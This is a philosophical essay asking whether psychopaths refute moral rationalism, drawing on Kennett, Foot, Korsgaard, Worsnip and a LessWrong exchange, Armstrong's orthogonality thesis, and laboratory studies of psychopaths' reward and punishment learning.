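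To get further, we have to assume that pain is bad in a way that gives everyone a reason to stop it, whoever is feeling it. Nagel offered an argument for this. If someone stands on your foot and ignores your protests, you not only dislike it but also resent it, because you think your pain gives him a reason to move. You must then admit that his pain would give you a reason to move if you were standing on his foot.

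This argument applies to a psychopath only if he believes that other people have a reason not to hurt him. Wonderly reports that psychopaths are quick to anger when others interfere with their aims, and Kennett and Cordelia Fine claim that they make exceptions of themselves in their value judgements. A psychopath who complains of unfair treatment and treats others the same way is inconsistent. But anger need not include such a complaint. A man can fight off an attacker without believing that the attacker had any reason to leave him alone, and a psychopath accused of inconsistency could adopt that attitude instead of becoming kinder. Nagel later allowed, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that some reasons are reasons only for particular people, though he still thought that pain gives reasons to everyone.

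The comparison with prudence has another weakness when applied to psychopaths. It works best against someone who looks after his own future but ignores other people, because he has to explain why his future interests give him reasons to act and other people's interests don't. The psychopaths Kennett describes neglect both, which may be foolish but isn't inconsistent in this way.

Pearce also argues that psychopaths lack full knowledge of other people's experiences. He admits that a psychopath can know that his victims suffer and can often predict their behaviour better than they can. But according to Pearce, a man who enjoys watching someone panic has misrepresented the panic, since there is nothing enjoyable about panicking. Pearce contrasts such a man with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. If the psychopath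 could represent another person's experience as though it were his own, hurting her would be like hurting himself.

Feeling a victim's pain in his own body would also give the psychopath the wrong kind of reason to make it stop, a selfish one that he could satisfy by looking away. The change Pearce describes would give him a new pain, but that doesn't show that he was missing a fact before. Pearce also says that virtually all of us have this illusion to some degree, so on his view a decent person who loves her own child more than a stranger's is irrational too. This is compatible with the convergence claim, since perfectly rational beings might still agree, but it means that psychopaths differ from the rest of us only in how irrational they are.

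Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, helps explain why it is tempting to call the psychopath ignorant. She imagines a person with brain damage who cannot see what a picture depicts, but could in principle work it out by measuring the positions of the lines and looking them up in an enormous rule book. He might correctly report that the picture shows a bowl of fruit without ever seeing one in it. A psychopath may know about other people's suffering in a similar way, inferring from a face that someone is in pain without being affected by it. Denham thinks the evidence about psychopaths supports Iris Murdoch's view that seeing a moral situation accurately goes together with being moved by it. A critic can reply that the man with the rule book has a defect of perception but reasons perfectly well.

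### Levy on harm and persons

Levy gives a more definite account of what psychopaths might fail to understand. He is writing about blame, not defending rationalism, but his argument could explain both imprudence and callousness by a single defect, which Kennett's does not. He bases it on mental time travel, the ability to relive past episodes from one's own point of view and to imagine future ones. A student who pictures her graduation can feel some of the pleasure now, which may help her keep working. Levy thinks many psychopaths are poor at this, which would explain why they do not work towards their goals.

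Levy assumes that a person is a being who can conceive of herself as lasting through time, with plans and projects of her own. Killing a person ends those projects, and injuring her interferes with them. Someone who can hardly imagine his own life as a continuing project will have trouble understanding that other people have such lives, and he will not understand this part of the harm he does to them. Levy finds signs of this in what psychopaths say. One said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Another conned and robbed elderly women and thought they had got their money's worth from his attention. These men seem to have missed more than their victims' fear, because they talk as if the victims had no lives for the crime to damage.

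If Levy is right, a rationalist like Smith has a straightforward reply to the convergence problem. A psychopath who does not understand what it is to be a person lacks some of the true beliefs that Smith requires of a fully rational agent, so his indifference would tell us little about what he would want if he understood. But this reply covers only psychopaths who have this defect, and Levy says the defect may be confined to low-functioning ones. He also warns that some of the supporting evidence comes from a study that did not examine psychopaths directly. High-functioning psychopaths are more troubling for a rationalist because they seem to plan well enough to have a normal grasp of what a plan is.

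Understanding may not be enough either. A con man needs to know what his victim hopes to do with her savings, because he has to promise her more of it. He could understand her plans and how losing the money will affect them, and still rob her.

### Emotion in responding to reasons

Coates thinks rationalists can admit that psychopaths' immoral conduct comes from an emotional deficit, because someone who can state the reasons for an act may still need emotion to respond to them. He considers this a better defence of rationalism than blaming the conduct on a separate failure of reasoning, and he draws on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues.

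Damasio studied patients with acquired sociopathy caused by brain injuries. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes asking one of them to choose between two dates for an appointment. The man spent almost half an hour listing considerations for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, he accepted at once. His intelligence was intact, but he could not stop deliberating. Damasio argues that feelings connected with past outcomes normally mark some options as good or bad before we compare them in detail. Without those feelings, a person may reason indefinitely or choose disastrously.

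This gives Coates a reason independent of morality to treat emotion as part of practical reason. Choosing a date for an appointment is plainly practical reasoning, and someone who cannot do it without feelings seems to need them to reason well. If Coates had counted sympathy as a rational capacity merely because psychopaths lack it, he would have saved rationalism by changing what "rational" means. His defence is also compatible with the original thesis, since moral norms can be norms of reason even if creatures like us need emotions to respond to them.

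But Damasio's patients decide badly about their own affairs, and many of the feelings they lack concern themselves. A psychopath might have enough fear and hope to manage his career but feel nothing when other people suffer. Given Damasio's findings, we would expect him to choose his own appointments well. To say that he is still failing to respond to a reason, Coates has to assume that the suffering of others is a reason for him, whatever he feels about it. Humeans deny this because they think sympathy would have given him a new end, and that without it he has overlooked nothing.

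Damasio's findings therefore support a conditional conclusion. If other people's suffering gives everyone a reason, an emotional deficit could explain why a psychopath does not respond to that reason, and the deficit would count as a rational one. This answers the argument that psychopaths refute rationalism because their problem is emotional, but it does not establish that such reasons exist.

### A human kind of rationality

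Philippa Foot's later work suggests a way to fill this gap. She had once allowed that a man might treat morality like etiquette, but she changed her mind in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argued that we evaluate living things by what their kind needs to live well. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt is defective too. Human beings need to cooperate, keep promises and help one another. Foot concluded that recognising these needs as reasons is part of reasoning well for a human being, and that a person skilled at pursuing wicked ends is not fully rational.

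A philosopher who follows Foot can treat moral rationality as a distinct kind of rationality, which depends on capacities for empathy and benevolence and on a resistance to causing harm. Kant tried to derive morality from reason without relying on such features of human beings, but this view makes them part of human reason. A psychopath who lacks them therefore has a rational defect on this view, however well he plans and whether or not he is irrational in other ways. The Footian account's advantage over Kennett's is that the successful psychopath who runs a company is not an exception to it.

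Critics can object that Foot's standard merely relabels the psychopath's lack of moral concern as irrationality. Foot has a partial answer, since she did not invent the standard to deal with psychopaths and thought prudence rests on it too. On her view, a man who ignores his own future is irrational because human beings need to look ahead, and no more basic idea of rationality supports prudence but not morality. If she is right, critics who consider imprudence irrational but callousness merely unpleasant need to explain the difference.

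An imprudent man usually frustrates desires that he has or will have, so we can show him that he has gone wrong by his own standards, whereas a callous man may frustrate none of his. He could agree that he is a defective human being and ask why he should mind, just as a man who doesn't care for music might ask why he should mind having unusually poor hearing. Foot's appeal to human needs avoids the circularity that Zarpentine warned Smith against, but she still has to explain why the needs of the species give reasons to a member who lacks the concerns that usually go with them.

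Her account supports the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason for human beings, but not the convergence claim about all rational minds, because another species with other needs would have other standards. Nichols's rational Martians could be indifferent to one another's suffering without being defective, if Martians live well that way.

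## The case that no actual person could settle the question

Kennett, Coates and their critics all accept psychopaths as a test of moral rationalism and disagree about the result. A rationalist can also reject the test. On this view, rationalism is a thesis about what people ought to do, and we cannot learn whether it is true by observing what particular people do or care about. If reason requires people not to cheat their friends, a psychopath who does it without a qualm fails to meet that requirement. Only philosophical argument can show whether the requirement exists.

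### Requirements that people break

Suppose a shopkeeper adds 27 and 15, forgets to carry the one and gets 32. Nobody would take this as evidence that 27 and 15 do not make 42. It would make no difference if he felt comfortable with his answer, or if half the town made the same mistake. Arithmetic is a standard for adding correctly, not a description of how people add.

Kant thought the moral law holds whether or not anyone follows it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everyone ought to be sincere in friendship even if there had never yet been a sincere friend. He also thought "ought" applies only to beings who can fail. A perfectly rational being would do what reason requires without feeling it as a demand, but human beings have inclinations that pull them away from what reason requires. On Kant's theory, it is therefore unsurprising that some people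 disregard morality.

In the same book, Kant did make a claim that a psychopath could refute. He wrote that even the most hardened scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were a better man when someone shows him examples of honesty and sympathy. A clear-headed psychopath who felt no such wish would be a counterexample to this remark about human beings but would not affect the moral law.

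Some rationalist claims are more vulnerable to evidence about actual people. The psychological thesis that Nichols attacks is about such people, so a rationalist who holds it cannot dismiss that evidence. It is less clear how vulnerable the convergence claim is. Nobody is fully rational, but what a nearly rational person wanted would be some evidence of what fully rational people would want, much as a good accountant's total is evidence of what a flawless calculation would give.

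### Korsgaard on reasons that fail to move us

A sum can be correct whether or not anyone cares about it, but a moral reason for action is something a person can act on. If a consideration does not motivate someone at all, we may doubt that it is a reason for him. Followers of Hume conclude that reason cannot be the basis of morality, because reason alone does not motivate anyone.

Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, answers them on Kant's behalf. She distinguishes "content scepticism", the doubt that reason alone can give us any guidance about what to do, from "motivational scepticism", the doubt that reason alone can move us to act. She argues that the second always depends on the first. If reason does give us moral guidance, finding people who are unmoved by it does not show that rational people could be unmoved.

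In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell sets out her argument in order to criticise it. She accepts that reasons must be able to move us, but adds that they must be capable of "motivating rational persons". They do not always succeed, because rage, grief or illness can stop people from being rational.

Korsgaard supports this by pointing out that the same thing can happen with means and ends. Suppose a man wants to keep his teeth, knows that he needs to see a dentist, has nothing better to do and still does not go. Hume would have to say that the man does not really want to keep his teeth, or that he wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks the man may instead be showing "true irrationality", which is her term for recognising a reason and failing to respond to it. We can even imagine a creature good at working out which actions would achieve its ends but never moved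 to perform them. Nobody would conclude from this that there is no reason to take the means to one's ends, and she thinks we should not conclude from someone unmoved by morality that there is no reason to be moral.

Bernard Williams argued that a person's reasons must connect with motives he already has. Korsgaard replies that these motives need not all be desires. Every rational being might also have a capacity to be moved by reason itself, and someone could have this capacity but fail to exercise it.

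If she is right, the existence of a psychopath who is completely indifferent to morality does not show that reason makes no moral requirements. Either there is no moral reason for him to respond to, or there is one and he is failing to respond to it. His indifference is compatible with both, so we can't tell which is true until we know whether reason has any moral content. This is a good defence against one argument, but it gives us no positive reason to believe in moral requirements of reason.

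### Cold flames

Russell thinks the defence is too easy. If a piece of wood will not burn, we can look for the cause and perhaps find that it is damp. We can also ask how flames ever set wood alight, and the answer is that they are hot. Suppose someone claims that there are cold flames that ignite things. Asked how, he replies that flames must ignite flammable things, because anything they failed to ignite would not be flammable. This is an evasion, and Russell thinks that Korsgaard's argument has the same form. She can cite grief or illness to explain why reason fails to move someone, but when it succeeds she says only that the person is rational. A Humean can at least explain what moves the person, namely desire.

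Russell also accuses her of assuming what she needs to prove. Someone might hold that reason imposes moral requirements but that even a rational person could be indifferent to them. She excludes this possibility by building the power to motivate into the idea of a reason. He concludes only that doubts about motivation remain a real problem after doubts about content have been answered, not that Hume was right.

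Her best reply is probably to compare action with belief. When someone follows a sound proof and accepts its conclusion, we do not usually ask for a special mechanism that connects the proof to his belief. Russell answers that actions change the world in a way that beliefs do not, and that this power needs explaining. But coming to believe something is also an event with causes, and it is not obvious that we understand those causes any better. If we can explain belief by saying that rational people believe what follows from their premises, a Kantian may wonder why we cannot explain action in the same way.

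If people without sympathy are regularly indifferent to others' suffering, and people with sympathy usually are not, then sympathy may be essential to moral motivation. A Kantian has to say instead that the lack of sympathy interferes with reason, or agree with Coates that emotion is how human beings respond to reasons. Research on psychopaths might help us choose between these accounts of how people come to act morally, even if it provided no evidence about what reason requires.

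### When "rational" means "moral"

Many people will suspect that the rationalist has made his claim that ethics follows from rationality true by definition. Suppose a critic introduces him to three amoral people. The first plans decades ahead, the second has never been caught in a contradiction, and the third wins prizes for logic. Each time, the rationalist answers that the person is not fully rational, and his only evidence is the person's indifference to morality. If he will always say this, no possible person could be a counterexample.

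The arithmetic example does not have this problem because we can check the shopkeeper's answer without trusting the rule he broke. We can put 27 coins on the counter, add 15 more and count them. To answer the charge of circularity, a rationalist needs a similar way to identify the psychopath's mistake, one that does not assume that moral considerations are reasons for him.

Coherence is the obvious candidate for a standard of rationality. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip proposes a test for whether a combination of attitudes is incoherent: we should be able to see that it is without deciding whether there are good reasons for any of the attitudes in it. For example, a lecturer intends not to break a strike, believes that marking papers would break it, and intends to mark papers. Someone who thinks the strike is noble and someone who thinks it is absurd can agree that her attitudes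 are incoherent. The test therefore makes coherence independent of morality in the way the critic demands. If every amoral person turned out to be incoherent in this sense, the rationalist would have a strong and surprising result.

Julia Markovits, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, argues in her book *Moral Reason* (2014) that it is incoherent not to value humanity. As Worsnip reconstructs her argument, it starts from any end at all, such as flossing one's teeth. She thinks it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more basic end it serves. Someone who values flossing must therefore value healthy teeth, and so must value avoiding pain or living longer, and so must value himself. Anyone who values himself must also value humanity, in other people as well as in himself. Every agent has some ends, so every agent who does not value humanity is incoherent somewhere along this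 chain. That would include a psychopath who only wants another beer.

But the chain fails Worsnip's test at its first step. Valuing flossing without valuing healthy teeth seems peculiar because we judge that there is no other good reason to floss. Someone who valued flossing for its own sake would have odd values, but they wouldn't contradict each other. Worsnip thinks the other steps have the same fault. The final step matters most for psychopaths, and it looks no sounder than the first. A man who thinks only he matters may be badly wrong, but he can apply that view consistently all his life.

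On this account, psychopaths can pass the clearest independent test of rationality, which is coherence. Some may fail it, since incoherence is common in all kinds of people, but amorality itself would not make them fail.

### The flat-earther's defence

Worsnip nevertheless thinks that immorality is irrational, because he thinks rationality requires more than coherence. He describes a man who believes that the earth is flat. The man knows that scientists unanimously disagree, but he believes they are all part of a conspiracy. His beliefs are coherent, but we still consider him irrational because he has excellent evidence that the earth is round and does not respond to it. An amoral person may be irrational in the same substantive sense if he knows that his conduct hurts people and does not treat this as a reason to stop.

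The distinction between coherence and substantive rationality affects how we should read some famous arguments against rationalism. Philippa Foot, when she still compared morality with etiquette, wrote that we can convict the man who rejects morality of villainy "but not of inconsistency". Williams thought it was bluff to call a cruel man irrational for being cruel. Worsnip agrees with both if they mean coherence. But to show that the cruel man has no reason to be kind, they would also have to show that he is substantively rational, and Worsnip thinks they conflate the two senses. The simplest argument from psychopaths is open to the same objection.

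He supports this with the case of Ben, who very much wants to avoid doing wrong but believes, without justification, that animal suffering hardly matters. Ben knows that eating meat causes such suffering and eats it with a clear conscience. If eating meat is in fact wrong, Ben has a reason to stop even by Williams's standard, because stopping would serve a desire he already has. Yet in one sense Ben does not seem irrational. So the fact that an amoral man also seems rational in this sense doesn't show that he has no reason to be moral.

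Errol Lord offers the critic a reply. He holds that rationality requires us to respond only to reasons that we know how to use, and that knowing how to use a reason involves some disposition to act on it. An amoral person, such as a psychopath, has no such disposition, so on Lord's view he is not irrational, even though the moral reasons exist. But as Worsnip points out, the same argument would excuse a flat-earther, who is not disposed to believe what scientists tell him, and most people will find that too generous.

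The comparison with the flat-earther answers part of the circularity charge. We already criticise people for ignoring good evidence, so nobody invented this kind of irrationality to deal with psychopaths. But the comparison doesn't supply a moral equivalent of the photographs and voyages that show the earth is round. Those count as evidence even for people who disagree about the earth's shape, whereas whether another person's pain gives a psychopath a reason is exactly what is in dispute.

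Worsnip thinks the critic has the burden of proof. If both sides agree that morality places requirements on us, the critic should explain why these requirements give us no reasons. That is a fair demand on Foot, who believed in moral requirements. It has less force against someone like Mackie, who thought ordinary moral claims are false.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The same dispute took place less formally in 2013 on LessWrong, the forum where David Pearce defended his argument about egocentric illusion. One commenter understood the user PrawnOfFate to be claiming that any sufficiently rational mind would arrive at roughly human ethics. The commenter thought sociopaths were a pretty good counterexample, because they can be good at achieving their goals, so their condition does not appear to be a flaw in their rationality.

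A second commenter agreed, but pointed out that PrawnOfFate already had a reply, which was that sociopaths are less rational than other people because they are more biased towards themselves. The commenter rejected this reply, saying that PrawnOfFate seemed to judge rationality by how well it led to an ethics he already accepted, when he should have judged it by how well it served whatever values a person had.

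The first commenter then pointed out that psychologists identify personality disorders partly by people's trouble getting along with others. That trouble could come from flawed reasoning or from values that clash with everyone else's, and only flawed reasoning is irrational in the forum's usual sense. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because so many human goals involve other people. The commenter suggested that everyone stop using the word "rational" for a while and say what they meant instead.

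In *All of PrawnOfFate's Comments + Replies*, someone tells PrawnOfFate that "arbitrary" and "biased" are value judgements, and he replies that they are built into rationality. Another commenter objects that this assumes the conclusion. PrawnOfFate has a point, since we ordinarily treat bias as a defect of reasoning. If a judge at a wine competition always gives first prize to his own wine, we can show that he is biased by covering the labels. But this test works because he is trying to find the best wine. A sociopath who puts himself first may not be trying to find out whose interests matter most. To call his preference a bias, we have to suppose that there is a correct answer that gives other people more weight, and he would want to know how anyone had established that.

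They had the same difficulty when a commenter imagined a king in ancient Mesopotamia whose subjects worshipped him as a god. The commenter doubted that such a man would do best by following Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. PrawnOfFate asked what "best" meant, and said that if Kant's theory was correct, following it would necessarily give the morally best result. That is true, but the commenter's doubt was about what would be best for the king himself.

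PrawnOfFate also had a weaker fallback position. "Since no claim has a probability of 1.0," he wrote, he needed to argue only that a clear majority of rational minds converge. But uncertainty about a universal claim does not turn it into a claim about most cases. I can be 90 per cent sure that every egg in a box is fresh without believing that only 90 per cent of them are.

Psychopaths are too rare to refute the claim about most minds, but human beings are a poor sample of rational minds. Another commenter observed that we share nearly all our evolutionary history and brain structure. Most of us also have two hands, but that is no reason to expect most intelligent species to have two hands. Falling back on the claim about most minds protects convergence from a few exceptional humans, but it also gives up most of the support that convergence might get from the agreement of the rest.

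### Arguments from possible minds

Some opponents of convergence hardly need the example of sociopaths because they argue from what kinds of mind could exist. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals too complicated for any agent to keep track of. He uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals in a wide range of situations.

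Armstrong begins with AIXI, an idealised design that chooses the actions that best serve whatever goal its designer gives it. The designer could change the goal and leave the rest of the design alone. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong then considers real agents. He argues that anyone who denies that an efficient real agent could have some particular goal must believe that a whole civilisation would be bound to fail to build one, even with a million years, vast resources and every motive to succeed. He finds this very hard to believe of any ordinary goal.

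Armstrong appeals to human variety only at the next stage, where he argues that people could build machines of roughly human ability with almost any goal. If even one human being has had a goal, he reasons, people should be able to build a machine that has it, and his examples range from saints and firefighters to serial killers. He also has arguments that do not depend on unusual people. For instance, an employee may work hard at a task he does not care about because he wants his salary, and a machine could have that task as its final goal. The case for the orthogonality thesis would therefore lose very little even if psychologists proved that every sociopath was very bad at planning.

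Armstrong argues directly against convergence among machines more capable than any human. The designers would have their own goals and would try to keep the machine's goals from drifting away from them. For convergence to hold, these efforts would have to fail nearly every time, even when the designers knew about convergence in advance. He also notes that convergence sounds plausible when described as all rational beings following the same morality, but ridiculous when described as all highly efficient algorithms performing the same task.

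A moral rationalist could reply that an agent that is extremely good at getting what it wants may still fail to respond to reasons. The possibility of such an agent refutes convergence only if being effective is enough to make it rational, and Kant never thought it was. But Armstrong's argument is very damaging to the view that skill at choosing means produces moral concern by itself, and it does not depend on any facts about human psychology.

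According to Myers and Everett in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the thesis does not imply that intelligence and morality are statistically independent, and the two could be positively correlated in practice. Most of the minds that ever exist might share an ethics even though minds with a different ethics are possible. Myers and Everett also mention philosophers who expect a closer connection, including Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Alan Gewirth, who argued that an agent who ignores other agents' basic rights contradicts himself. If Gewirth were right, the psychopath could be faulted for incoherence alone, and the rationalist would have the independent standard that Markovits was looking for.

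### How much one amoral person should change our minds

A calculation with invented numbers may clarify what these replies achieve. Suppose we think it 50 per cent likely that all fully rational minds would converge on the same ethics. We then observe someone who pursues his aims competently and has no moral concern. We think we would be 90 per cent likely to come across such a person if convergence is false. If convergence is true, we put the likelihood at 60 per cent, because there might well be amoral people whose reasoning has flaws we had failed to notice.

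To find our new degree of belief, we take the probability that convergence is true and we observe such a person, and divide it by the total probability of observing him:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40

The observation lowers our confidence in convergence only from 50 to 40 per cent, because we would have been fairly likely to make it even if convergence were true.

Suppose we have studied the man thoroughly and can rule out hidden irrationality almost completely. If convergence were true, we would hardly ever find someone like this, so the 60 per cent becomes 5 per cent. The same calculation gives 0.025 ÷ 0.475, and belief in convergence falls to about 5 per cent. The result differs only because we are more confident that he has no hidden flaw, which is why Kennett's attempts to find one matter so much. But if convergence concerns people who respond correctly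 to every reason, a perfect score on a planning test would not rule out every relevant flaw, so it would not justify lowering the figure from 60 to 5.

We also cannot repeat the first calculation for every amoral person we meet. If the first man had a flaw we did not detect, the next one may well have it too, so a hundred such people might be only slightly better evidence than one.

Finally, suppose the claim concerns only ideal requirements and implies nothing about what actual people are like. We are then just as likely to meet a competent amoral person if the claim is true as if it is false. Whether both probabilities are 90 per cent or both are 60, meeting such a person leaves a 50 per cent belief in the claim unchanged. The Kantian reply is meant to secure this result, but the same reasoning rules out using facts about actual people to support the claim. Smith therefore can't count the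 growing agreement about slavery as evidence for convergence without also counting competent psychopaths as evidence against it.

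## Whether laboratory tasks show poor means-end reasoning

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that it is irrational to want something and ignore the means of getting it. If psychopaths regularly did this, they would be irrational by a standard that doesn't depend on any view about morality. Heidi Maibom thinks laboratory experiments show they do. Her evidence comes from tasks in which people learn how to act from reward and punishment, as a child learns to raise her hand to get the teacher's attention. Psychopaths do worse than other people on several of these tasks, but their lower scores may or may not result from poor reasoning.

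### The maze and the card game

The American psychologist David Lykken published one of the earliest of these experiments in 1957. He used parts of a pinball machine to build a "mental maze" with 20 steps. At each step the participant faced four levers. Only one took him to the next step, and one of the other three gave him an electric shock. He went through the maze repeatedly while the experimenter counted how often he pressed the levers that shocked him. To avoid the shocks, he had to learn what psychologists call "passive avoidance", which means holding back from a response that brings punishment. According to Jurjako and Malatesti, Lykken's psychopaths pressed the shock levers more often than his comparison group did.

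A lever that gives a shock sets the participant back no more than the other two wrong levers. Avoiding it is a means to avoiding pain, not to finishing the maze, so a man who hardly minds the shock has little reason to avoid it. Later results partly support this explanation. By the 1980s, researchers had found that psychopaths reliably did worse when their mistakes brought shocks, but not when their mistakes cost them money. Joseph Newman, another American psychologist, then found a deficit with money too, in psychopathic delinquents who could win money as well as lose it. He and David Kosson followed this up in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), giving 60 adult prisoners a similar task on a computer. When a task involves only punishments, psychopaths perform normally. Their trouble seems to arise when they have to watch for a penalty while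 pursuing a reward, and indifference to pain would not explain that.

In 1987, Newman, Patterson and Kosson designed a computer card game that puts people in this position. The player starts with ten chips, each worth money. When he presses one button, he sees a card from a pack of 100. He wins a chip if it is a jack, queen, king or ace, and loses one if it is a number card. He can press the other button to end the game whenever he likes.

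The chance of losing is 10 per cent for the first ten cards in the pack and rises by 10 percentage points with every ten cards after that, until the last ten all lose. On average, a player gains eight chips from the first ten cards (nine wins and one loss), six from the next ten, then four, then two. He breaks even on cards 41 to 50 and loses more with each ten cards after that. He can therefore expect to leave with about 30 chips if he stops after 40 or 50 cards, and with none if he plays the whole pack.

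Psychopaths kept playing longer than the comparison group, and other researchers found the same pattern in children with psychopathic tendencies. The player has to learn the odds from his own wins and losses, and the early cards suggest that playing pays, so playing a little too long is not a mistake in reasoning. But someone who keeps playing through a long run of losses seems to neglect an obvious means of keeping his money.

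### Reversals and bad decks

In *Risky decisions and response reversal*, Mitchell, Colledge and colleagues (2002) gave two further tasks to men in three high-security institutions in the London area. The psychopathic men scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, and the comparison inmates scored below 20. The two groups were similar in age and in their scores on a non-verbal intelligence test.

In the reversal task, two shapes appear on a screen and the participant clicks on one. The computer displays "correct" or "incorrect". Once he has chosen correctly eight times in a row, the rule changes without warning. In a reversal, the shape that was right becomes wrong, and vice versa. The researchers counted how many errors each man made before mastering the new rule. Four of the nine stages were reversals, and the groups made the following average numbers of errors.

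| Reversal | Psychopathic inmates | Comparison inmates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.10 | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.29 |

The differences on the first and fourth reversals were statistically significant. The fourth came just after the hardest stage, in which participants had to shift their attention from shapes to lines. Six of the 21 psychopathic men and four of the 21 comparison inmates failed that stage and went no further.

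The psychopathic men were clearly worse at two of the reversals, but on the other two they made no more errors than anyone else. If they had been unable to give up a response that was no longer rewarded, they would have failed all four. Their scores on the first and fourth reversals also varied widely, with standard deviations larger than the averages, so probably a few of the men made many errors and the rest made few or none.

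The other task was the Iowa gambling task, which researchers first used with brain-damaged patients. The player chooses 100 cards from four decks, without being told in advance how many he will choose. Every card wins some money, and some also bring a loss. Ten cards from a bad deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, a net loss of $250, while ten from a good deck win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $250. At those rates, a player would lose $2,500 by choosing only from bad decks and win $2,500 by choosing only from good ones.

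The bad decks are tempting because they pay twice as much per card. One of them has just one loss, of $1,250, in every ten cards, so a player may be several hundred dollars ahead before he has any reason to avoid it. He does learn from the instructions that some decks are worse than others and that he can do well by avoiding them.

The 20 comparison inmates in Mitchell's study gradually moved towards the good decks. The 20 psychopathic inmates took more cards from the bad decks overall and improved less, though the difference in improvement was significant only by a lenient, one-tailed test. The money was not real, and the men received nothing for taking part or winning. Two earlier studies had found that psychopathic adults played about as well as comparison groups, although their procedures differed from the standard one. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*,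 found no general relation between psychopathy and performance on the Iowa task among Chinese offenders. In a separate dice game, only the antisocial part of psychopathy was associated with risky choices. The gambling results are therefore weaker evidence than the results on passive avoidance, which several research groups have found.

### Maibom's argument

Maibom tests psychopaths against Kant's principle that a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means in their power. Participants in the gambling task want to win money, and to do so they have to learn which decks to avoid. Other participants learn this, so it can be learned, but psychopaths learn it less well. Maibom concludes that they do not will the necessary means to their own ends. She draws the same conclusion from their errors in passive avoidance.

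She also connects this failure with morality. A person who fixates on one goal and cannot keep other considerations in mind will overlook risks to himself, and he is also likely to overlook other people's welfare and any moral rules that stand in his way. If so, a single defect in practical reasoning could explain why psychopaths are both imprudent and immoral.

The principle applies only to ends a person actually has, and Mitchell's participants had nothing to gain by winning. A prisoner who found the bad decks' big payouts more entertaining than a high score didn't violate the principle by choosing those decks. This objection doesn't apply to the card game with chips worth money, at least if the players wanted the money.

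A more general difficulty is that nobody can learn something just by intending to. A player may fully intend to find the good decks, concentrate as hard as he can and still not find them. He has then willed the means and failed only in carrying them out.

### The comparison with colour-blindness

Jurjako and Malatesti develop this difficulty by asking what it takes for a means to be "in someone's power". Maibom's argument depends on the answer, but she does not give one. It is not enough that ordinary people would use the means in the same situation, because the person may lack their abilities. Most shoppers who want tasty apples would choose them by colour, but a blind woman cannot, and it is rational for her to choose them by taste.

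Jurjako and Malatesti think that a means is available to a person only if he is also aware of it. They borrow an example from Bernard Williams, in which someone orders a gin and tonic but gets a glass of petrol and drinks it. This is a terrible way to satisfy his desire for gin, but he isn't irrational, because he doesn't know the glass contains petrol.

Jurjako and Malatesti then imagine a colour-blind woman doing a reversal task. On a green screen, a yellow circle wins points and a red square loses them. She cannot see the red square against the green background, so she responds to the circle and does well. Then the rule is reversed, so that she has to respond to the square. She will make far more mistakes than people with normal colour vision, but nobody would say that she has failed to will the means to her end. Jurjako and Malatesti think that psychopaths may similarly fail to register,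 in a form they can use, the punishments and rule changes that other participants pick up.

This reply needs evidence that psychopaths miss the information, since someone who had it but ignored it would get the same score. Jurjako and Malatesti find that evidence in the two leading explanations of why psychopaths do badly on these tasks. Newman attributes the poor performance to attention, and James Blair attributes it to emotion.

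### Newman on attention

Newman thinks that psychopaths have trouble shifting their attention from what they are doing to anything else that matters. Arnett and Smith (1992) describe how he applies this idea to punishment. An unexpected loss makes anyone more aroused. Most people then pause and take in what has happened. In psychopaths, the arousal instead intensifies whatever they are already doing. Because they do not pause, they are less likely to learn which signs came before the loss and to notice them next time.

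If Newman is right, narrow attention should sometimes be an advantage, and apparently it is. In one experiment, participants had to respond to the middle letter in a row and ignore the others. They had to press one way for A or S and the other way for G or H. A row such as GGGAGGG is difficult because the surrounding letters call for the wrong response. When a cue showed where the target would appear, the surrounding letters distracted psychopaths less than other people. When the cue pointed to both places, the two groups were about equally distracted. The same habit of attention that makes psychopaths lose chips in the card game makes them better at this task, which suggests that the habit is not a general inability to reason about what to do.

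Newman's explanation may not cover all psychopaths. Smith, Arnett and Newman (1992) report that his studies grouped psychopaths and other prisoners by anxiety level, and that anxiety appeared to affect whether psychopaths did badly at passive avoidance. They also report that two earlier studies using standard clinical tests of brain damage found no difference between psychopaths and comparison groups.

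### Blair on emotion

Blair believes that people normally learn from reward and punishment by attaching feelings to things. If choosing an object has cost you money, you come to feel slightly bad about it, and you avoid it next time without having to work out why. He thinks this learning happens largely in the amygdala, and that the frontal cortex then uses the feelings to choose between options. He thinks that in psychopaths the feelings do not attach properly, especially unpleasant ones.

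*Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information* (Blair, Morton and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 21 psychopathic and 19 comparison inmates. On each turn, the participant saw pictures of two objects, such as a raccoon and a duck, chose one, and then saw how many points it had won or lost him. The computer had randomly given each of ten objects a value from minus 1,600 to plus 1,600 points, so participants could learn the values only by trying the objects.

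The psychopathic men made more errors than the comparison inmates in all three kinds of choice, and the difference was largest when both objects lost points and the right choice was the smaller loss. The psychopathic men got those choices wrong 22 per cent of the time and the comparison inmates 9 per cent. The error rates were 13 and 8 per cent when both objects won points, and 9 and 4 per cent when one won and the other lost.

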